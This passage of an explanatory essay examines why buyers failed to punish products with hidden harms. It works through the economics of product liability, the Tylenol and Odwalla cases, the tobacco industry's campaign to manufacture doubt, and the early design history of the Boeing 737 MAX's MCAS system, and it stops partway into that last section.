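# Products whose hidden harms went unpunished until disaster, litigation or regulation, and what AI shares with them

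## How buyers are supposed to punish a dangerous product

A latent harm is an injury from a product that buyers cannot see when they buy or use it. Several widely sold products of the past century caused latent harms and kept selling after there was evidence of the danger. Cigarettes cause lung cancer and heart disease, and their makers publicly disputed the evidence for decades. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months. Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which also happen to many people who never took it. Leaded gasoline put a poison into the air that everyone breathed, including people without cars. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used as insulation, causes cancers that appear decades after a worker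 inhales it.

Each of these makers, or its industry, eventually faced some penalty after a disaster, a wave of lawsuits or a regulator's order. Economists have a respectable theory that buyers should have penalized them much sooner, which raises the question of why it took so long. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, some of whose harms may also be hard to see when it is sold.

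In theory, buyers who think a product is dangerous will avoid it or pay less for it, so its maker loses money. A maker that foresees this loss will spend something to remove the danger. Economists call a danger "priced" when the maker's earnings or market value reflect it. In their 2010 article *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell doubt that the law needs to make manufacturers pay for injuries to their customers (the duty known as product liability), at least for widely sold goods. One of their main reasons is that falling sales already provide much of the incentive to make products safer.

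### Tylenol and Odwalla

Their first example is Tylenol, the painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after swallowing capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol's share of the American market for non-prescription painkillers fell from 35 percent to 5 percent on Polinsky and Shavell's figures, or to 7 percent according to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983). The company recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of about $100 million before taxes.

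*The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that in surveys commissioned by Johnson & Johnson, 87 percent of Tylenol users understood that the maker was not responsible for the deaths, yet 61 percent said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again. Half felt the same about the tablets, although the poisoner had used capsules. Buyers were reacting much more to danger than to fault. They came back after the company relaunched the capsules in triple-sealed packages and gave away 80 million coupons. A year after the deaths, Tylenol's market share was nearly 29 percent. By 1985 it was 34 percent, after an estimated $300 million of spending on the recall and promotion, according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*. It probably helped that buyers could check for themselves whether a seal was broken.

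Investors reacted too, and economists measure such reactions with an event study. The analyst estimates from earlier trading how the share normally moves with the market, subtracts that from its actual movement around the day of the news, and attributes the remainder to the news. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, applied this method to the Tylenol poisonings and found that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market losses far exceeded its direct costs and the losses it shared with other painkiller makers. Estimates of the fall differ. In Moore's account, the share dropped seven points from 46 1/8 within a few days, roughly 15 percent, and then settled in the low 40s, whereas *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) put the loss of value at about 29 percent, or $2.31 billion. Part of the gap probably comes from how many days one counts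 and what one assumes the share would otherwise have done.

Mitchell took his result as support for a 1981 theory by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler. In their theory, a trusted brand earns a little extra on every unit it sells. A maker that cuts corners saves money today but loses those extra earnings once buyers find out, so the brand acts as a bond for the maker's good behaviour. The argument depends mostly on buyers finding out.

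The second example, Odwalla, involves a real defect. The Californian juice company sold its apple juice unpasteurized. On October 31, 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of food and medicines, announced a recall after 13 reported cases of infection with a dangerous strain of the bacterium E. coli, according to Food Safety News' *Odwalla Apple Juice E. coli Outbreak*. One child died, and about sixty other people fell ill. Sales are usually said to have fallen by 90 percent, a figure that Polinsky and Shavell give for 1996 and the company profile *Odwalla Inc* gives for the immediate aftermath. That may be too high for any period longer than the first days. The Los Angeles Times' *Odwalla Says Sales Hit Could Be Worse* reported that in the weeks after the recall the chief executive said sales had fallen by less than half, even though apple products had made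 up more than half of the business. He had good reason to play down the damage, but customers were evidently still buying the orange juice.

*Rotten Fruit, Black Crud And The End Of Odwalla*, a 1998 opinion piece in The Seattle Times, cited the Odwalla episode as proof that publicity, markets and lawsuits together protect consumers. But it also noted that Odwalla had dismissed inspectors' concerns during a period of rapid expansion. Buyers did not know about the risk, so sales fell only after children became ill.

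In both cases people fell ill within hours or days, laboratories could identify the cause, and news reports named the brand. Polinsky and Shavell list nine other products that lost sales, including Audi cars. Because they chose these examples for their falling sales, the list shows that buyers can punish a dangerous product but not how often they do.

### The chainsaw guard

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the theory with a chainsaw. A safety guard costs $25 and reduces expected accident losses by $100, which could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury costing $100,000. A buyer who understands this will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, because she comes out $75 ahead. The maker therefore adds the guard to win her business, even without a law requiring it.

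With imperfect information, they add, the market will generally produce less safety than it should. A little algebra shows how much less. Let s be the share of the loss that the buyer both sees and bears. The guard is then worth s times $100 to her, and it sells only if

s × $100 > $25,

that is, if s is greater than one quarter. More generally, a precaution that costs c and prevents an expected loss of L sells when s exceeds c/L. It is worth having whenever c is less than L. The market therefore leaves out every precaution whose cost lies between sL and L. If buyers see and bear a tenth of the loss, makers will fit guards that cost up to $10 and omit all those that cost between $10 and $100, although each of these would save more than it costs.

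Polinsky and Shavell do not use the share s, but their numbers show two ways it can fall below one. The first is misperception. They imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average to its owner, who believes the harm is only $0.75, so s is 0.75. She puts the full cost at $10.75 instead of $11, so if she values the widget at $10.85, she will buy it and end up 15 cents worse off. The second is insurance. A buyer whose insurer pays her medical bills has less reason to care about them, though she still bears the pain and suffering, which are uninsurable. If half of the harm is of that kind, s is 0.5 even for a fully informed buyer. Together, the two effects reduce s to about 0.38, which is still enough to sell the $25 guard.

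So sellers may still take a cheap precaution when buyers know little about the danger. Buyers can also overestimate a danger. The Tylenol users who swore off tablets, for example, behaved as if s were greater than one. The serious problems start when s is close to zero.

### When buyers cannot see the loss

Polinsky and Shavell say that market responses to a dangerous product weaken if losses are low, infrequent, hard to trace to the product, concealed, or delayed until many years after use. In such cases, they write, firms might suffer "only a modest, or possibly no, decline in sales".

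When a loss is small or rare, most buyers never experience it or hear of anyone who has. When it is hard to trace, an injured buyer may blame her age or diet. When it is delayed, early buyers have already been exposed by the time anyone learns of the danger, and the distant penalty has little effect on the maker's decisions now. At a discount rate of 8 percent, avoiding a certain loss of $100 million in twenty years is worth only about $21 million today. Concealment differs in that the maker causes it. A firm that knows the loss is $100 while its customers think it is $10 makes more money by not correcting them, so the conditions that let a danger go unnoticed also give the maker a reason not to disclose it.

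The two authors treat all this as the exception among goods that sell in large numbers. Journalists and regulators have strong reasons to look into a product that millions of people use, and a large firm with many product lines has more reputation to lose. The authors cite drugs and automobiles as products where these forces tend to be strong. They call this a central tendency, and grant that a widely sold product may still do harm that is rare, untraceable or slow. Cigarettes, leaded gasoline and Vioxx were all sold very widely, so they are a fair test of this presumption.

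Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before buying it, and a diner can judge a meal by eating it. A patient who takes a pill for pain learns whether the pain went away, but not whether the pill raised her risk of a heart attack from, for example, one in a hundred to one in fifty. If she has a heart attack, she does not know whether the pill caused it, and if she doesn't have one, she has learned almost nothing about the risk. Diners soon stop returning to a bad restaurant, but buying the pill again does not help her judge its safety. Many products have some qualities that buyers can judge and others that they cannot. Smokers can judge a cigarette's taste but not what it is doing to their lungs, so the market will reward makers for the taste.

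Some victims never bought the product. Polinsky and Shavell treat them separately, because even perfect information does not help them. A pizza parlour that poisons its diners will lose business, but its customers have no particular reason to stop ordering if its delivery van runs over pedestrians. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and for it s is zero by definition. Polinsky and Shavell cite Exxon, whose revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 to $23.6 billion in the next. That is thin evidence, since an oil company's revenue follows the price of oil, but the argument does not depend on it. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

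### Liability, regulation and insurance

Liability corrects for a low s by making the maker pay for the loss. If the chainsaw company must pay for every injury, each saw without a guard costs it $100 in expected damages, so it spends the $25 on a guard even if no customer understands the danger. The saw's price also rises to cover the remaining injuries, so buyers who know nothing about the risk still pay for it. But damages also cover only a share of the loss, because some victims will not connect the injury to the saw, some cannot prove it, and some will find that the company has no money left. If the maker pays only a fifth of the loss, the $25 guard saves it $20. Liability, like the market, therefore works less well when losses are hard to trace or slow to appear. Polinsky and Shavell concede that a court might overlook a precaution because of the same lack of information that leads buyers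 and regulators to overlook it.

Safety regulation does not rely on buyers' choices. A regulator can require a safety guard, or demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, as the FDA does with new drugs. Its effectiveness depends on what it can find out, its budget, and its independence from the firms it oversees.

A buyer's own health insurance lowers s, as the widget example showed, but a maker's liability insurance can make danger more expensive for the maker if the insurer can see the risk and charges a higher premium for it. Liability insurance also affects whether victims get paid. Odwalla faced its lawsuits with $27 million of insurance and $10 million in cash. The company behind the Jack in the Box restaurants had spent $56 million on the lawsuits that followed its own E. coli outbreak in 1993, more than Odwalla's insurance and cash combined. A firm that cannot pay the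 full damages it owes is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

How much liability adds to product safety in practice is disputed. Polinsky and Shavell point to studies of three industries in which lawsuits multiplied but safety did not measurably improve as a result. For makers of small aircraft, the cost of defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell no faster than before. Polinsky and Shavell also note that legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, and they conclude that for many widely sold products liability is not worth its cost.

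In their reply from the same year, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the evidence is far too slight for that. The studies are few and use crude proxies, and the case for market discipline rests on anecdotes, one of which, Tylenol, involved a crime rather than a defective product. They also believe that people whom a maker has wrongfully injured should be able to hold it to account, whatever the effect on accident rates. Two of their objections matter most for products with latent harms. The first is that the market may correct itself only after most of the damage is done. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. The second is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation prompt and inform one another. A lawsuit is sometimes the only way a reporter or a regulator learns what a maker knew,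 a possibility that Polinsky and Shavell themselves mention briefly. If this is common, s depends partly on the courts, and buyers who lost the right to sue would also learn less about the danger.

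## Tobacco: how an industry kept known evidence in dispute

Cigarette sales are hard to reconcile with the theory that buyers abandon a dangerous product once they learn of the danger. Medical journals published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, the popular press reported it within two years, and most American adults had heard about it by 1954. Yet cigarette consumption per person in the United States did not peak until 1963. Because the studies were public, the manufacturers concealed their own opinion of them and spent heavily to make the link to cancer look unsettled.

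### The evidence of 1950

In England and Wales, the number of deaths that doctors attributed to lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, far faster than the population grew. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained the rise, while others suspected car fumes, tarred roads or tobacco. A few small studies already pointed to tobacco. In a 1939 German study, only 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men. English-speaking researchers largely overlooked the German work until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

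Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, tested the suspicion on a larger scale. They used a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and hospital social workers interviewed 709 people with lung cancer. For each one, the social workers also interviewed a patient who did not have cancer but was of the same sex and five-year age group, nearly always in the same hospital. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

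Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The odds of having smoked were therefore about fourteen times as high among the men with lung cancer. That ratio is shaky because it rests on only two non-smokers among the cancer patients, but the smokers with lung cancer also tended to smoke more. Among smokers, 26 percent of the men with lung cancer had recently smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5 percent of the others. Doll and Hill also estimated relative risks, meaning the rate of the disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Their estimates were 6 for people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day, 19 for 10 a day, 26 for 20 a day and 49 for 35 a day. They called these figures speculative because they had to guess London's smoking habits from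 those of their hospital patients.

An interviewer who knows that a patient has lung cancer might press harder for a history of smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because their interviewers had questioned 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. The smoking habits they recorded for these people matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, not those of the true cancer cases.

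In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar study in the same year. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3 percent were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 percent of hospital patients of the same ages without the disease. Fifty-one percent of the men with lung cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for two decades, compared with 19 percent of the other patients.

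An individual smoker could not have discovered any of this from experience, because the connection could be seen only by counting cases among many people. Nearly all men with lung cancer had smoked, but so had 96 percent of the men without cancer in Doll and Hill's study. The disease also appeared 20 to 50 years after a man started smoking.

### Honest doubt

Some of the doubt came from outside the industry. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll's later recollection of the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and physicians to accept the 1950 conclusions. Doll and Hill had themselves reported the awkward result that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not. Ronald Fisher, the most eminent statistician of the time and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, emphasized this result. He suggested that some gene might incline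 people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, Wynder among them, published a simple answer. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let a be the share of smokers who carry the gene, and b the smaller share of non-smokers who do. Smokers will then get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by the ratio

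(1 + a(k − 1)) / (1 + b(k − 1)).

This ratio stays below a/b however large k is. So if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, the gene can explain the difference only if it is more than nine times as common among smokers. For the heaviest smokers, the gap would have to be larger still. Nobody had found a gene, or any other trait, that differed nearly that much between smokers and non-smokers.

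By then researchers had also followed large groups of healthy people to see who fell ill, which avoids the problem of biased memories. Doll and Hill enrolled about 40,000 British doctors in such a study in the early 1950s. In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the American government's chief spokesman on public health, published a scientific committee's review of all this work, covering 25 case-control studies and seven follow-up studies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* reports that, overall, smokers in the seven follow-up studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

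The committee rejected two contrary studies, both by the American Tobacco Company. They compared tobacco workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general public. People with jobs are healthier on average than the general public, which includes people too ill to work. The company's researchers also did not know which of the workers smoked.

### The industry's response

The companies had settled on a strategy ten years earlier. Late in 1953, Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave 44 percent of them skin cancer, and national magazines covered the story at length. On December 15, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they feared the industry might not survive, and they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to help.

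John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded the executives to support scientific research instead of simply attacking it. On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They said they accepted an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products were not injurious. They also announced a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to pay for independent research. They promised it a scientific director "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" and a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

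The committee looked credible. Its director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity, and it gave grants to real scientists at good universities. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from a similar body that the sugar industry had set up in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Much of the money went to general cancer research that was worthwhile but unlikely to settle whether cigarettes caused the disease. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the whole design depended on giving academics a financial tie to the industry, so that fairly one-sided evidence would look like a controversy among experts.

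Some of the industry's own scientists had reached the opposite view. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British side of the industry toured American laboratories, including those of tobacco companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming. None of these men published these views at the time.

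Most of this became public through lawsuits in the 1990s, above all one that the state of Minnesota filed in 1994 and settled in 1998. The Justice Department drew on these papers in *United States v. Philip Morris*, which it filed in 1999 under the civil part of the federal law against organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury and ruled against the companies in August 2006. CNN Money (2006) reported that she traced their conspiracy to the Plaza meeting. In section headings collected by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, she wrote that the companies began jointly denying a link between smoking and disease in the 1950s "Even Though Their Internal Documents Recognized Its Existence", and that one motive was fear of what such knowledge would do to them in court.

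The companies disputed this, arguing in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that they had made the promises in the Frank Statement sincerely and kept them. That defence has some force for January 1954, when many doctors were still unconvinced and a few memos by chemists did not amount to a company's settled opinion. It is much weaker for the years after 1964, when the companies kept denying what nearly every independent expert accepted. In 2009 an appeals court unanimously upheld Kessler's finding of fraud. Her account may understate what the companies knew, because some of the evidence no longer exists. She found that eleven Philip Morris executives had violated an order to preserve documents and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

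### Doubt as concealment

The cigarette companies kept some facts secret, but the main facts about smoking's harms were publicly available. The companies hid their own judgement of the danger and gave the public a false one. Buyers reasonably assume that a manufacturer knows its product better than they do, so when a company says it has looked into a danger and found no proof, many people take that as some evidence of safety. But a company that knew the danger was real would have the same reason to make that claim.

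In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the industry's lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote a memo about the previous twenty years. As SourceWatch quotes it from Kessler's ruling, he described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". This was easier than arguing that cigarettes were safe, which few scientists would have been willing to say. The companies only had to persuade smokers that they could wait for the results of more research, which the companies were funding.

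One can express this in the terms of the chainsaw example. A smoker will try to quit if

p × L > V + W,

where L is the harm she would suffer by continuing if the scientists are right, p is the probability she gives to their being right, V is the pleasure she would lose, and W is the pain and difficulty of stopping. Published studies raise p, and the Frank Statement was an attempt to lower it. If a smoker would quit at a p of 0.6, the companies only had to keep her at 0.5. They didn't have to bring her down to zero.

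How much smoking the campaign caused is uncertain. Kessler had to decide whether the companies had committed fraud, not how many people would have quit without it. Doctors offer a rough comparison, because they could judge the evidence themselves and so were harder to mislead. Cigarette smoking among the British doctors whom Doll and Hill followed roughly halved in the first twenty years of the study, a much faster fall than in the general population. But doctors also saw patients die of lung cancer, and they differed from other people in income and education, so the comparison cannot isolate the campaign's effect.

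### What buyers and investors did

Smokers did react to the news at first. The Department of Agriculture estimated that American consumption fell nearly 9 percent, from 3,886 cigarettes per adult in 1952 to 3,546 in 1954. Tobacco shares fell too. In a background memo written at the time of the Plaza meeting, Hill & Knowlton reported that salesmen were alarmed and that the fall in shares was causing grave concern, although it also expected earnings to rise that year because a wartime tax on profits was ending.

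The fall lasted two years. Consumption per adult began to rise again in 1955, passed its 1952 level in 1958 and peaked at 4,345 cigarettes in 1963. It dropped by about 3 percent in the year of the Surgeon General's report, then partly recovered. The longer decline began only in the 1970s, and because the population was growing, total sales kept rising until 1981, when they reached 640 billion cigarettes. By the mid-1990s consumption per adult was about 2,500, a fall of some 40 percent over three decades, or less than 2 percent a year. Tylenol, by comparison, lost a larger share of its buyers within weeks because of a crime its maker did not commit.

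Many smokers responded to the scare by changing brands. Filter cigarettes had about 1 percent of the American market in 1952 and about half of it by 1960. Smokers could see and taste a filter, but whether it protected them was a credence quality. Consumers Union, which tested products for its members, had measured the tar and nicotine in 27 widely sold brands by February 1953 because, it complained, cigarette advertising gave no reliable answers. From 1952 to 1956, the filter in Lorillard's Kent, a leading brand, contained asbestos. Many smokers of filter or low-tar brands also drew harder, or smoked more cigarettes, to get the nicotine they were used to. A 2001 National Cancer Institute review found no evidence that half a century of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. In the formula, filters reduced the L that smokers expected but did little to reduce the L they suffered.

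The finance professor Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris returned 19.75 percent a year between 1957 and 2003, the best record of any surviving company in the original S&P 500. The index returned about 11 percent. He attributed this partly to fear of lawsuits, which kept the shares cheap and so let shareholders who reinvested their dividends buy more of them. On that view, the stock market priced in some of the danger, but a low share price does little to discourage a company whose profits keep growing. Philip Morris's shares lost more than a fifth of their value on a single day in April 1993, but the cause was a cut in the price of Marlboro to compete with cheaper brands.

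### Why addiction protects the seller

Tylenol users who became afraid of it could switch to another painkiller the same evening. A smoker who believes all the medical evidence still faces W, the difficulty of stopping, which is large because of nicotine. Most American smokers say they want to quit, and at least a third try each year. Only 3 to 5 percent of those who try without help are still not smoking six to twelve months later.

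This changes what a loss of trust costs the manufacturer. Suppose a cigarette company earns $100 million a year, bad news stops anyone new from starting to smoke, and 5 percent of existing customers quit or die each year. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the company's future earnings would be worth $1.25 billion without the news and about $730 million with it, or nearly three fifths as much. The company can also raise its prices, because the remaining customers are those least able to quit.

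In practice people kept taking up smoking, and most of them were teenagers. The formula protects them less than it seems to. Someone who has never smoked has no W, but in deciding whether to start, she is also deciding whether to acquire one. Young people who take up smoking commonly expect to quit within a few years. To weigh the decision properly, she would have to foresee how hard quitting will be, and she can only learn that by becoming addicted.

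The companies knew more about nicotine addiction than their customers did. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1963 memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. According to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler found that the manufacturers controlled nicotine levels in cigarettes to create and sustain addiction, and that they denied doing so. In April 1994, seven tobacco chief executives told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

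Addiction also made the doubt that the companies spread more effective. Smokers who found it painful to quit were looking for a good reason to put it off, and they could use the open scientific question as one.

### Did smokers already know?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has argued that smokers were not deceived about the risk, at least by the 1980s. He used a 1985 telephone survey that asked more than 3,000 Americans how many out of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, and 37 among smokers. Viscusi put the true figure at between 5 and 10, and concluded in his 1990 article *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* that people would smoke more if they were better informed. If he is right, buyers already overestimated the expected harm, p × L, and the industry's campaign had failed or did not matter. Viscusi has testified for cigarette companies, but other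 researchers have also found that people give high answers to his question.

The survey shows much less about the years when the industry's campaign mattered most, because it took place 35 years after Doll and Hill's paper and almost 20 after the first warning labels. In a Gallup poll of January 1954, only about four in ten Americans said that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Most of the people dying of lung cancer in 1985 had started smoking before that poll.

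Lung cancer is also only part of L, because smoking kills more people through heart disease, strokes and other lung diseases combined. Richard Doll, Richard Peto and their colleagues estimated in 1994 that smoking kills about half of all persistent smokers. When Viscusi asked people about smoking deaths from all causes, their average guess was a little over half. He considered this another overestimate because he put the truth at between 18 and 36 in 100, but it was about right by Doll and his colleagues' estimate. In a later essay on product liability, Viscusi writes that people tend to overestimate small risks of death and underestimate very large ones, and are more likely to underestimate hidden risks. Someone thinking about a single disease may see smoking as a small risk, but the lifetime risk of dying from it is very large.

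The psychologist Paul Slovic raised a different objection. People who give a high number for 100 imaginary smokers may not apply it to themselves, especially if they intend to quit soon. In 1997 the economist Michael Schoenbaum found some support for this in a survey of Americans in their fifties and early sixties. Light smokers and people who had never smoked gave fairly accurate estimates of their own chance of living to 75, but heavy smokers were far too optimistic about theirs. Most adult smokers also say they would not start if they could choose again, which would be surprising if they had overestimated the danger when they began. I think that by the 1980s smokers knew cigarettes were dangerous, and that many of them had learned it after they were addicted.

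### Did regulators stop the market from working?

John Calfee, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising in the United States, blamed his former employer. In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), he pointed out that cigarette companies used to compete by frightening smokers about rival brands. Advertisements of the early 1950s promised less irritation, less coughing and less tar. These promises reminded readers that cigarettes irritated the throat and contained tar, so the companies were spreading bad news about their own product to take customers from one another.

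In September 1955 the FTC issued guidelines that discouraged health claims in cigarette advertising. Companies still competed to lower tar in the late 1950s, and by Calfee's account the tar in cigarettes fell by roughly 40 percent in about three years. In 1960 the FTC persuaded the companies to drop tar claims as well. This freed them from a contest that none could safely leave alone, which, by Calfee's argument, explains why they accepted the limits so readily.

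A later episode fits his view that smokers responded to information about danger. From 1967 American broadcasters had to give free time to anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette commercials, and cigarette consumption per adult had fallen about 7 percent by 1970. When Congress banned the commercials from January 1971, the free messages largely disappeared too, and consumption rose for the next three years.

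The dates fit Calfee's main claim less well. Consumption per adult was already recovering when the FTC issued its guidelines in late 1955, and it kept rising while companies competed over tar. The advertisements' message was also partly false. They told smokers that some cigarettes were dangerous and that the advertised brand was the remedy, which encouraged worried people to switch when they might have quit. After the FTC allowed tar claims again in 1966, the companies competed on tar for decades, which led to the "light" cigarette. By 2006 about 80 percent of American smokers smoked such brands, according to an anti-smoking lawyer quoted by CNN Money, and Kessler banned the label because it misled people about the danger. Calfee's defenders can fairly reply that the misleading tar figures came from the FTC's own testing method, which used a smoking machine that did not draw harder when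 the nicotine ran low, as a smoker might.

### Why smokers lost in court

Lawsuits could have corrected what the market missed. Smokers began suing in March 1954, two months after the Frank Statement, and they or their families filed some 800 cases over the next forty years. The companies paid no damages in any of them.

In the early cases the companies argued that they could not have known. In 1960 a Florida jury found that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's fatal lung cancer but that their manufacturer could not have foreseen it, so the company did not have to pay. Green's lawyers had no access to memos like Teague's. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, wrote that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful.

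After warning labels appeared in 1966, the companies could argue that smokers had known the danger and chosen to accept it. In public they still maintained that nobody had proved any danger. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but each was useful in its own setting. In 1980 Paul Knopick of the Tobacco Institute passed on a warning from the industry's lawyers that the companies could not defend continued smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

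The companies also protected themselves by making lawsuits expensive. They contested every motion and never settled, so a single case could take years and cost millions of dollars. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, wrote in 1988 that the company won by making the other side spend all its money.

The case that came closest was brought by Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who started smoking at 16 and sued three manufacturers in 1983, a year before she died of lung cancer. Her lawyers obtained thousands of internal documents. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000 from Liggett, finding that the company had broken a promise, made in its early advertisements, that its cigarettes were safe. It was the first such award against a cigarette maker. But the jury also held Cipollone 80 percent responsible for her illness, which defeated her claim that Liggett should have warned her.

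An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law on warning labels, as Congress had amended it in 1969, protected the companies from claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. Smokers could still sue over lies, conspiracy and broken promises. The Cipollone family, whose lawyers had spent far more than the award was worth, dropped the case later that year.

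The documents mattered more than the verdict. In 1994 newspapers and members of Congress received copies of thousands of pages that a paralegal had taken from Brown & Williamson's lawyers, and the first academic research based on such papers appeared in 1995. Also in 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers, and the companies could not defend themselves by arguing that the state had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and most of them settled together in 1998.

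## Boeing 737 MAX: how a control system was hidden from regulators and pilots

The 737 MAX, a version of Boeing's 737 airliner that entered service in May 2017, had a control system that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Because the hazard was in software, it was easier to hide than the link between smoking and cancer, which cigarette makers could dispute but not hide. Airline pilots' manuals did not describe the system until after it had helped to bring down an aircraft in October 2018. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, and within three days the United States had joined other countries in grounding the MAX. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

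Two investigations produced most of the public evidence. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with managers and regulators, all gathered by Democratic staff. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The other account is harder for Boeing to dispute, because the company accepted it in an agreement with the Justice Department (2021) that postponed its prosecution. In that agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived regulators. The two accounts agree on the main events but assign blame differently.

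### Larger engines on an old design

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably design a new aircraft. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By the end of August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

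The 737 dates from the 1960s, when passengers usually boarded by stairs, and it sits close to the ground. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the runway by only 17 inches. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to push the nose up even further. Test pilots also felt the control column go slack during a wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew flown at high speed, although federal rules require smooth resistance. Airline pilots would not normally fly such a turn, but an aircraft that fails the test may not get a certificate from the Federal Aviation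 Administration (FAA), which decides whether airliners are fit to fly in the United States.

Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and chose software instead. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, used a sensor on the side of the fuselage that measured the angle of attack. If the reading was high while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, the flight-control computer tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would activate again, and could keep doing so.

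The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. If each sensor gave a false high reading on, say, one flight in 100,000, a system that relied on one sensor would misfire at the same rate. A system that acted only when both sensors agreed would misfire on about one flight in 10 billion, assuming the sensors failed independently. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so this precaution, like the chainsaw guard, would have been cheap.

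### The value of avoiding a simulator

The FAA decides whether a new aircraft is airworthy and how much extra training pilots need before they can move to it from an older version. A separate office, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, makes the training decision, choosing one of five levels from A to E. A pilot can complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours. Level D generally requires sessions in a full-flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars, and pilots earn their airline nothing while they are training.

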